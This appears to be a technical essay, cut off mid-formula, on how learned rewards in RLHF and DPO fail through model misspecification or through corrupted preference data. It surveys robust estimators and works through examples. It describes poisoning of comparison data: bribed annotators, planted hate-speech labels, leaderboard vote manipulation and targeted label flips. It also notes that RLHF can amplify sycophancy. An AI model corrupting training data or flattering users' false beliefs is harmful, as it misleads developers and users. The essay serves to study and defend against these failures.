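# Separating model misspecification from adversarial corruption in reward learning

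## Learning a reward from comparisons, and two ways it goes wrong

Reward learning is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down in advance what the system should aim for. People judge samples of its behaviour, a statistical model converts their judgements into a numerical score (the reward), and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of large language models use to make answers more helpful and less harmful. Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

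A reward learned this way can be wrong because the statistical model cannot represent how sincere people choose, or because someone planted or altered some of the comparisons. Either problem can make the model fit the data poorly, and an analyst who sees only the comparisons may be unable to tell which one is the cause.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good human-written answers. Annotators compare pairs of its responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score so that score differences predict which response people choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and remains the common way to model preference data, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).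 It sets

probability of choosing A over B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

The formula can also be inverted to convert a choice probability into a score difference. If annotators choose A over B with probability p, then under Bradley-Terry r_A − r_B equals the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if annotators pick A in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 7 to 3, so A must score ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 above B. The choice probabilities determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same.

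Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In practice they maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). Suppose A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The sum is then 70 log σ(d) + 30 log σ(−d), which is largest when σ(d) = 0.7, so the fit gives the same difference of 0.847. Fitting is harder with more responses because a single set of scores has to fit every pair at once. A real reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the text, so it can score responses that no annotator has compared.

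The last step trains the language model against these scores. The model acts as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty of τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from where they started. Liu and colleagues give the exact optimum, in which each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

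Because of that exponential, a small τ turns a modest lead in the comparisons into near-certainty in the policy's behaviour, even when the lead should have gone the other way. Suppose A and B are the only two responses, the starting model produces them equally often, and A scores 0.847 higher. With τ = 1, the trained policy produces A 70% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it produces A 99.98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

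### Misfit and corruption

Misfit, which statisticians call misspecification, means that no reward in the model class reproduces honest annotators' choice probabilities. Its size, δ, is the largest difference, across all pairs, between those probabilities and the probabilities under the best-fitting reward.

Misspecification can arise when annotators overlook subtle errors. For example, suppose they compare three answers to a medical question: a fluent, correct one, an equally fluent one with a single wrong dose, and a rambling one. Each fluent answer beats the rambling one 90% of the time, because readers see at once which is better written and few check the dose. To match those rates, Bradley-Terry has to give the two fluent answers equal scores, which predicts a 50–50 split between them. But when readers compare those two directly, more of them check the dose because nothing else differs,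 and the correct answer wins 75% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce all three win rates, even though every annotator was sincere.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general form. The log odds of a choice equal the difference in value that a careful judge would see, multiplied by the attention the comparison receives, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no such habits, attention only rescales the reward, and a reward still fits. If attention varies from pair to pair, a reward generally does not fit. A reward can also fit the choices and still be wrong. If no reader had noticed the dose, the shares would have been 90, 90 and 50, and a reward would fit them perfectly but give a dangerous answer the same score as a correct one.

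Data that can cause this kind of misfit is common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the standard problems with preference data. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the point, describes a vote on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Besides inattention, differences in taste can also cause misfit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Yu, 2026) starts from a classical result on voting, which shows that when the choices of people with different tastes are pooled, the group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores for A, B and C can match all three preferences.

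Corruption means that someone has planted or altered comparisons to change what the system learns. These comparisons make up a fraction ε of the data. For example, the maker of a food supplement might pay some of the annotators to pick whichever answer recommends its product. Their choices would then carry no information about which answer is better. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of malicious annotators who mark hate speech as desirable so that a content-moderation system learns to let it through.

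A small share of votes can be enough to change a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that about a thousand planted votes could shift the rankings in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena without bot protection. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two real votes out of 57,477. The second result involves no attacker, but it shows that an attacker might need very few votes when the top models are close.

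Some cases fall between the two faults. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors to improve its models, and that several were fired for having an AI do the work. They were presumably saving effort, not trying to steer the result. That motive puts them outside the definition of corruption, but the same arithmetic of bad data applies to their work.

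### Injected and replaced data

The damage a given ε can do depends on how the bad comparisons enter the dataset. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) distinguishes two models, contaminated sampling (more plainly, injected data) and corrupted sampling (replaced data).

With injected data, the corrupted comparisons arrive independently of the honest ones. For any pair,

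observed share = (1 − ε) × honest share + ε × anything from 0 to 1.

Statisticians call this Huber's contamination model, and learning theorists still use it, for instance in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). It fits cases where bribed annotators receive a random share of the work.

With replaced data, the attacker picks out honest comparisons and overwrites them, possibly after seeing how the annotators chose. All that remains is a limit on the distance:

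observed share and honest share differ by at most ε.

This suits someone with access to the database. *LARP* (2025) uses the same idea in current machine-learning terms, with an adversary who inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons of A with B, honest comparisons favour A 80% of the time, and ε = 10%. Under injection, 900 comparisons are honest and 720 of those favour A. If the other 100 all go to B, A's observed share is 72%. Under replacement, the attacker starts with 800 honest choices of A and changes 100 of them to B, which lowers the share to 70%. Replacement is the stronger attack because the attacker can avoid comparisons that B had already won. Horowitz and Manski prove more generally that any honest distribution possible under injection is also possible under replacement, so an analyst who can rule out replacement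 can conclude at least as much as one who cannot, and usually more.

In both formulas, ε is the fraction of a single pair's comparisons that are overwritten. An attacker who can overwrite 5% of a dataset made up of three equally frequent pairs can make all the changes to one pair, which raises ε for that pair to 15%.

### What more data cannot settle

An estimate from comparisons can be off because there are too few comparisons. This statistical error shrinks toward zero as data is added. If the true share of comparisons that favor A over B is 70%, the standard error of the estimate is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.46 with 10,000.

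Other uncertainty remains however much data is collected. To isolate it, econometricians suppose that the sample is unlimited, so that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly, and then ask what that distribution implies about the quantity of interest. If several values of the quantity would produce exactly the same distribution, the data do not identify it. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, strictly separates this identification question from inference in finite samples. In Horowitz and Manski's set-up, each record is either genuine or erroneous, but the analyst never sees which, and collecting more records in the same way does not reveal it.

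Xing's model has the same difficulty without any attacker. Suppose annotators choose one response over another 55% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of about 0.2. The two responses may be close in value (a gap of 0.2 at full attention), or they may be far apart but differ in a way that is hard to notice (a gap of 2 at a tenth of the attention). Another million votes would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

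Data that cannot identify a quantity exactly usually still narrow its range. The identified set contains every value compatible with the observed distribution and the stated assumptions. Missing answers are a simple example, following Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003): if 90 of 100 annotators answer and 63 of them choose A, the share of all 100 who would choose A lies between 63% and 73%. An analyst can reduce that interval to 70% by assuming that the ten silent annotators resemble the rest, but that assumption cannot be checked against the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes rewards in RLHF as partially identified, and dependent on how developers pool the annotators and which comparisons they happened to collect.

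### Three responses at 70%

In a small example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Annotators choose A over B in 70% of comparisons, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 70%. There are enough comparisons that we can treat these shares as exact.

The majorities agree on an order, with A first and C last, but their sizes don't fit Bradley-Terry. Under that model, A's lead over C in log odds must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.695. Adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the odds of A over C should be 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which gives a share of 49/58, or about 84.5%. The observed share is 14.5 points lower. Since the shares are exact, sampling error cannot explain the gap. Either the model is wrong about how honest people choose, or somebody has tampered with the votes, or both.

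An analyst has to guess the cause before repairing anything, because the two standard repairs treat the data differently. The repair for misspecification keeps every comparison and fits a better model, one that allows for varying attention or differing tastes, while the repair for corruption is to trust some of the comparisons less.

Suppose the analyst blames corruption and discards votes for C until A's share over C reaches the expected 84.5%. That takes about 17 of every 100 comparisons of A and C, more than half of the 30 that C won. If the annotators were honest, the analyst has discarded most of the real preferences for C to make the data fit a formula. Discarding data on this scale is plausible. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that developers commonly filter out or down-weight items on which annotators disagree. In their experiments,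 dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They see good grounds for such filtering where people have no real opinion to report. Where people do have one, the 18.6% would measure how often filtering distorted the verdict.

The opposite mistake is to blame misfit and adopt a model flexible enough to match all three shares. If someone planted votes for C, that model reproduces them, so a better fit helps the attacker more. Methods that try to account for every annotator's values are vulnerable in the same way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines one that learns from annotators with different rewards and seeks the policy with the highest average value to them. In the paper's worst case, a single annotator exaggerates a preference about a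 feature that no annotator, including that one, cares about. The resulting policy is worth almost nothing to the group, although a good one was available.

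## What a reward model that does not fit converges to

Maximum likelihood still produces Bradley-Terry scores when the shares are 70%, 70% and 70%, although no scores reproduce all three. With enough comparisons, the fitted scores settle on fixed values that are a compromise among the three shares. The statistician Peter Huber worked out in 1967 what such a fit settles on, and the econometrician Halbert White developed the theory further in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982).

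### The closest reward in the class

Take the average log probability that a set of scores assigns to the observed choices. As comparisons accumulate, this average approaches its expected value. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, splits that expected value into two terms. One depends only on the data. The other is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model's predictions. Changing the scores changes only the divergence, so the scores with the highest likelihood are the ones with the smallest divergence. For comparisons, the fit minimises

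sum over pairs of ρ × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where ρ is the fraction of all comparisons spent on a pair, p is the observed share and q is the share that the scores predict. The bracket is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If some reward matches every share, the fit finds it. If none does, the fit converges to the reward with the smallest sum, which is called the pseudo-true reward. (Bradley-Terry scores have only one such minimum, up to a constant, as long as the compared pairs link all the responses together. A neural network may have several.)

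In the running example, suppose each pair receives a third of the comparisons. By symmetry A's lead over B equals B's lead over C, so call both d. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.7 + 0.7.

The left side is A's predicted wins over B and C, and the right side is A's observed wins. The solution is d ≈ 0.576, so the fitted reward predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C 76% of the time. Every prediction is off by 6 percentage points, so δ is 0.06 if all the annotators were honest.

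The three misses are equal because the fit has to get each response's total wins right. If it gives A too few wins over B, it must give A equally many extra wins over C. An error in one pair therefore spreads to the others. Suppose the honest shares were 70%, 70% and 84.5%, which Bradley-Terry fits exactly, and an attacker lowered only the last one to 70%. The fitted lead of A over B would fall from 0.847 to 0.576, even though the attacker changed no comparisons of A with B.

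Misspecification barely raises the training loss. The Bradley-Terry fit reaches an average loss of 0.619 per comparison, and the lowest that any model could reach on these data is 0.611.

According to White's summary, the estimates converge to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be right for a particular quantity of interest. Here the fit recovers the majorities' order, A then B then C, but makes A's lead over B a third smaller than the A–B votes alone imply.

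### A narrow interval around the wrong number

With finite data, the fitted scores scatter around the pseudo-true reward. For a single score difference, the variance of that scatter is approximately

J / (n H²),

where n is the number of comparisons, H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per comparison, and J is the variance of its slope. With several scores, H and J become matrices and the formula becomes H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n. J sits between two copies of H⁻¹, which is why statisticians call this the sandwich variance. If the model is correct then J equals H, and the formula shrinks to the usual 1/(nH).

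Suppose the running example has 30,000 comparisons, with the pair drawn at random each time. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.0174 for A's lead over B, and the sandwich estimator gives 0.0171. Either way, the 95% interval is centred on 0.576 and runs from about 0.54 to 0.61. The comparisons of A with B alone imply a lead of 0.847, about sixteen standard errors away. A hundred times more data would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centred on 0.576.

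So the sandwich corrects the width of the interval but not its centre. David Freedman objected in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) that the usual standard errors are nearly right when the model is nearly right, and that when the model is badly wrong, a better variance does not help because the estimate is of the wrong thing. Shalizi, reviewing a later book by White, notes that estimates often keep their bell-shaped distribution even when the model is badly wrong, so the shape of their scatter may not reveal the problem.

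### Every majority right and the ranking wrong

In the running example the compromise at least keeps the order. It need not. Xing shows that when choices are not too lopsided, the pseudo-true reward is approximately a weighted projection of the log odds. That is, the scores approximately minimise

sum over pairs of ρ × (observed log odds − score difference)².

With three responses and equal sampling, this gives each response a score equal to a third of the sum of its log odds against the other two. In the running example, A scores (0.847 + 0.847)/3 ≈ 0.565 and B scores 0, so A leads B by 0.565, close to the exact 0.576.

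Xing then builds a case where the projection gets the ranking wrong. A careful judge would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but annotators notice the gap between B and C easily and the larger gap between A and C hardly at all. (Perhaps B and C are laid out the same way, so that C's mistakes stand out, while A looks different from both.) The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The majority favours the better response in each pair. But with C set to 0, the projection scores A at 8ε/3 and B at 10ε/3, so it ranks B first.

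The result doesn't depend on ε being tiny. At ε = 0.4, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. The exact fit puts B ahead of A by about 0.12 because B beats C so often. It therefore predicts that B beats A in 53% of comparisons, but the actual rate is 40%. A policy trained on this reward with τ = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, would produce B about 77% of the time and A about 23%.

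A learned reward can fit the preference data perfectly and still mislead. If annotators add the same bonus to every answer that agrees with the user, a Bradley-Terry model learns the bonus as part of the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how such a bonus affects the policy. Under weak optimisation, agreement with false beliefs becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose a starting model endorses a user's false belief 10% of the time, and the learned reward gives every endorsement an extra 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the trained model endorses it 94% of the time. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and that behaviour drifted accordingly in every configuration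 they tried.

### The limit depends on which pairs people compare

The weight ρ in both formulas above matters only when no reward fits exactly, because the weights then determine which pairs the model fits worse. With an exact fit, every term in the sum is zero at the same scores, whatever the weights. The table repeats the running example with the same annotators and the same 70% shares, changing only the mix of comparisons.

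| Comparisons collected | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.576 | 0.576 | 1.152 |
| A–C 80%, the other two pairs 10% each | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.901 |
| A–B and B–C only | 0.847 | 0.847 | 1.695 |
| A–B and A–C only | 0.847 | 0 | 0.847 |
| A–C and B–C only | 0 | 0.847 | 0.847 |

In the last three rows the model fits its own data perfectly, so a developer would see no sign of misfit. A developer who never compares A with B concludes that they are equally good, and one who never compares A with C overestimates how often A would beat C.

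No mix of pairs can reverse the order in the running example, because A's fitted lead over B always stays between 0 and 0.847. In Xing's example, however, if A–C and B–C comparisons are equally common, the projection ranks A above B only when A–B comparisons make up more than half the data.

Ordinary regression has the same problem. A straight line fitted to a curve has a slope that depends on where the data points lie along the curve, and Buja and colleagues conclude that analysts must rethink what a slope means under misspecification. One response is to choose the target first, as Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* for public rankings of language models such as LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They define a model's score directly from the choice probabilities, for instance as its average win rate or an equal-weight projection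 of the log odds. They build confidence intervals for that score that remain valid when Bradley-Terry is wrong.

In the running example, the equal-weight projection gives A a lead of 0.565 over B however often each pair comes up, as long as every pair comes up sometimes. This removes an arbitrary influence on the answer, but it doesn't make the choice probabilities more trustworthy. It also doesn't prevent Xing's reversal, since that example already weights the pairs equally. Frauen and colleagues stress that no single ranking rule is best for every purpose, so somebody still has to choose one.

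### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

When annotators have different tastes, the reward model converges to a similar compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the model can give each response any score.

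As described earlier, each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins at the best fit. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it has more predicted wins in total. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by average wins.

In the running example the averages are 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. With equal sampling, the fit uses nothing else about the data. Each of these sets of shares has the same averages, and so leads to exactly the same reward:

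- A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 70%
- A over B 50%, B over C 50%, A over C 90%
- A over B 90%, B over C 90%, A over C 50%
- A over B 100%, B over C 100%, A over C 40%

The last set contains a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C usually beats A. A developer who keeps the fitted scores but not the comparisons cannot tell which of these populations produced the scores.

Average wins also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the answer covers the grant and 20% gain 10. On average, covering the grant gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the answer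 with the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and its score is 1.39 below the alternative. With only two answers, Bradley-Terry fits these votes perfectly, so no test of fit could detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to numerical ratings would instead converge to the average value. This relies on the strong assumption that people can report their values on a common scale.

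Borda count, which the fit uses to combine honest differences, also gives annotators a reason to vote dishonestly. An annotator who wants B to come first can vote for C over A, even if they think C is worse, because this lowers A's average without lowering B's. Such a vote counts as corruption even though it comes from a real member of the population whose other votes may be sincere.

### Direct preference optimisation as a projection

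So far the reward model could give each response any score, and the misfit came from how people choose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can fail even when people follow Bradley-Terry exactly. DPO defines the reward of a response as τ times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot change every probability independently, and there are many rewards it cannot represent. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the closest reward the model can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

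Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The policy starts from equal probabilities and has one parameter, θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. Suppose the training data is unlimited, honest and exactly Bradley-Terry, but nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is truly better by 1, so DPO sets τθ close to 1, which lowers the probability of the second. With τ = 1, training reduces the probability of the best response from 33% to 9% and the policy's average reward from 2 to about 1.85.

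If we change only the number of comparisons, making it equal for every pair, the same calculation gives θ ≈ −0.43. The best response rises to 48% and the average reward to about 2.17.

Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with standard RLHF, where a separate reward model could learn the rewards 2, 3 and 1 correctly. Optimising the same limited policy against those rewards could not lower its average reward. To fix the problem in DPO, they propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so the fit can match the comparisons without distorting the policy. In their language-model experiments, AuxDPO beat DPO on held-out human preferences.

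### How much misfit inference tolerates

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so a useful method has to tolerate some error. Most of the theory on how much error is tolerable comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions instead of from comparisons. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person's reward leads to their actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which wrong assumptions are harmless with unlimited data.

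The assumption closest to Bradley-Terry is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often, with a temperature that controls how consistent they are. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes it will recover the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But to rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the temperature. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless. A wrong assumption about how the environment responds to actions, or how heavily the person discounts the future, generally breaks the guarantee for all the standard models.

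Choosing the best action most often is enough here because the person chooses from a complete menu. This produces one probability per action, and some reward always matches those probabilities under the Boltzmann model. In Xing's example, every majority was right but the ranking still came out wrong. The data there are three pairwise shares, which have to agree with only two score differences, so there may be no reward that fits. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner never receives data that its model rules out, and the running example violates that assumption. The result about temperature still applies, since equal inattention on every pair only rescales a Bradley-Terry reward.

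These theorems also classify errors as harmless or harmful without measuring them. A slightly wrong discount rate counts as harmful, just as a very wrong one does. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to distances between rewards.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, bound the size of the error directly. Their positive result is

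expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler distance between how people really act and how the model says they act, given the true reward. So halving the divergence halves the bound. The number c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the reward's parameters change, and both the true and the assumed behaviour must have at least this much curvature everywhere. In tests on small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game with simulated biases, and on demonstrations from real people, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

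The bound is weaker when people are inattentive. For a single score difference judged with attention β, c can be at most β²/4, so the factor 2/c is at least 8 at full attention and at least 800 at a tenth of full attention. In the earlier case, where a true gap of 2 looks like 0.2 at a tenth of full attention, the squared error is 3.24, while the bound is at least 271. An analyst also could not compute the bound from the comparisons, because the divergence depends on the true reward.

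Without the curvature condition, there may be no useful bound. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model there is a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every situation and under every reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration, so if the range of possible rewards is unlimited, the error is too. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that appear in the dataset. Because actions are continuous, the probability density at those points can change a lot while the overall behaviour barely changes. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and unlikely in practice, since there is no reason for ordinary human biases to line up with the particular actions a researcher recorded.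 However, someone who can read and edit the dataset has a strong incentive to target those records.

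## What robust methods guarantee against corrupted comparisons

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay useful when some of the data are bad, and it measures their robustness by influence and breakdown point. The influence of a record is how far it can move the estimate, and an estimate has bounded influence if no single record can move it beyond some fixed limit. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad records that can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its value on the good records. One mistyped salary can move the mean of a thousand salaries arbitrarily far, so the mean breaks down at one bad record in a thousand, while the median doesn't break down until about half the records are bad.

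### One wrong label in a logistic fit

When a developer fits Bradley-Terry scores by gradient steps, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome. If A leads B by 3, the model gives A a 95.3% chance of winning. A vote for A then raises A's score by 0.047, while a vote for B lowers it by 0.953, so one mislabelled comparison cancels about twenty correct ones.

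When a model's scores are linear in fixed features of the text, flipping a label changes the push by the same amount whatever the current scores are (here 0.047 + 0.953 = 1). The change is proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build a defence on this fact in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*.

One flipped vote changes the final estimate more when people mostly agree. If A wins 95 of 100 comparisons with B, its fitted lead is 2.94, and flipping one of A's wins lowers that lead by 0.19. If A wins 50 of 100, the same flip lowers it by only 0.04.

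A binary label limits the damage one comparison can do only if the features are bounded too. Suppose a model's reward is θ for every 100 words of length, and in 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 100 words, the longer one wins 73 times. The fit gives θ ≈ 0.99. Adding one comparison in which the answers differ by 5,000 words and the shorter one wins drops the estimate to about zero. That comparison could easily be honest, since few people want an extra 5,000 words. The theory below avoids this breakdown by assuming that the features or the scores are bounded.

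### R3M and an offset for each label

Bukharin and colleagues call their method R3M. It adds an offset to the log odds of each comparison:

probability of the observed winner = σ(r_winner − r_loser + offset).

An offset of zero leaves ordinary Bradley-Terry. A large positive offset explains why a response with a low score won, without any change to the scores. Since offsets could explain every label this way, R3M charges a penalty of λ for each unit of offset. Training alternates between two steps. With the scores fixed, it gives each label its best offset, which is

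max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_winner − r_loser)).

With the offsets fixed, it then takes a gradient step on the scores.

At λ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so a label that matches the scores gets no offset, and a label that contradicts them gets an offset just large enough to close the score gap. R3M caps every label's push at λ, so the push from a contradicted label stays at 0.5 however large the gap. When A leads by 3, a wrong label cancels about eleven correct ones, compared with twenty without the cap.

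In R3M's theorem, an attacker chooses s of the n comparisons and gives each an arbitrary offset up to some fixed size. For a finite list of responses, the theorem bounds the average squared error in the score differences by a constant times (s + the number of scores to learn) / n. This bound shrinks to zero only if the corrupted share s/n does, so it does not guarantee convergence to the true score differences when an attacker controls a fixed 5% of the labels.

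The constant is also large. If score gaps and offsets together can reach 3, corrupting 1% of the comparisons adds about 78 to the bound on a squared error that cannot exceed 36. The theorem also sets the penalty λ at 1 per unit of offset. A unit of offset can never raise the log-likelihood by more than 1, so the best offset is always zero and R3M is ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer R3M, and the support for it comes from experiments with a tuned λ.

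Some of those experiments used simulated robots and flipped the labels on the pairs whose true rewards differed most. One of the robots was a runner called HalfCheetah. With 6.25% of labels flipped, R3M reached 90% of the return of a robot trained on the true reward, and the standard method reached 94%. With 25% flipped, R3M reached 21% and the standard method 9%, so both did poorly. R3M did better than the standard method in nearly all the other robot tests.

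Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B on human comparisons of dialogue and summaries, without adding any bad labels. With Claude 3 as the judge, the R3M version of DPO beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogue tests, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. R3M gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the rest. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain noisy preferences.

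Model misspecification could produce the same gains, since a non-adversarial bias would enter the formula in the same place as an offset added by an adversary. Bukharin and colleagues even recommend R3M for rewards that change too abruptly in some regions for a neural network to learn. R3M treats the data from those regions as outliers, which improves the fit everywhere else but, as they acknowledge, not in those regions.

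### Discarding the labels that fit worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume a stronger attacker, who reads the whole dataset and then overwrites up to a fraction ε of it, changing both the responses' features and the labels. They call this Huber contamination, although Huber's attacker only adds data and doesn't replace any.

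The reward step uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the scores and the 1 − ε share of comparisons that together have the highest likelihood. The algorithm fits the scores, sets aside the ε share of comparisons that those scores make least probable, refits on the rest, and repeats until the likelihood stops improving. This trimming handles only bad labels, so the algorithm filters out comparisons with suspicious features before trimming. A corruption-robust reinforcement learning method then finds the policy.

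With enough data, the policy's shortfall from the best one depends on ε and on what the comparisons cover:

- If the compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space, the shortfall is nearly proportional to ε.
- If they cover only the directions that a good policy needs, it is at most of order √ε + ε^(1/4).
- Under another coverage condition, it is of order √ε. This version also uses robust mean estimation, which averages data in a way that a few bad records cannot distort much, to compute the gradients for the policy.

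At ε = 1%, these powers of ε are 0.01, 0.32 (for the larger term) and 0.1. The bounds multiply them by factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. When the ε^(1/4) term dominates, corruption must fall sixteenfold to halve the bound. Mandal and colleagues tested the methods only in preliminary grid-world simulations and leave language models to future work.

More data does not remove these errors, and no method could remove them entirely. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) considers a system that shows two options per round and learns from the user's choice, while an attacker may flip up to C choices in total. Regret is the total value lost by not showing the best options. Oh proves that with d features the attacker can force a regret of order dC on any algorithm, and gives an algorithm whose added regret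 from corruption is of the same order. If the attacker can flip a fixed share of the choices, C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never falls to zero.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who sees each honest answer before deciding whether to flip it. The algorithm sets the weight of each comparison before the answer arrives, and gives less weight to comparisons where its estimate is more uncertain, because a single label could change the estimate most there. The objective is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. The corruption term in the regret bound is proportional to dC/α, so it is twenty times as large for the worst 5% of cases as for the overall average.

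### Discarding the pairs that could do most harm

Unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for labels that seem wrong, Yang and colleagues' method removes comparisons without using the labels. They assume an attacker may flip any K of the N labels, possibly to steer the model towards a chosen policy. The defender knows an upper limit on K but not which labels changed.

As described above, a flip changes a comparison's push by an amount that depends only on the features. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much harm flipping each pair could do, and the result is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the pair. The Trim-K method removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most harm and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

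The guarantee compares the result with DPO trained on the full, untouched dataset. The gradient error is at most

bias from removing good data + K × s / (N − K),

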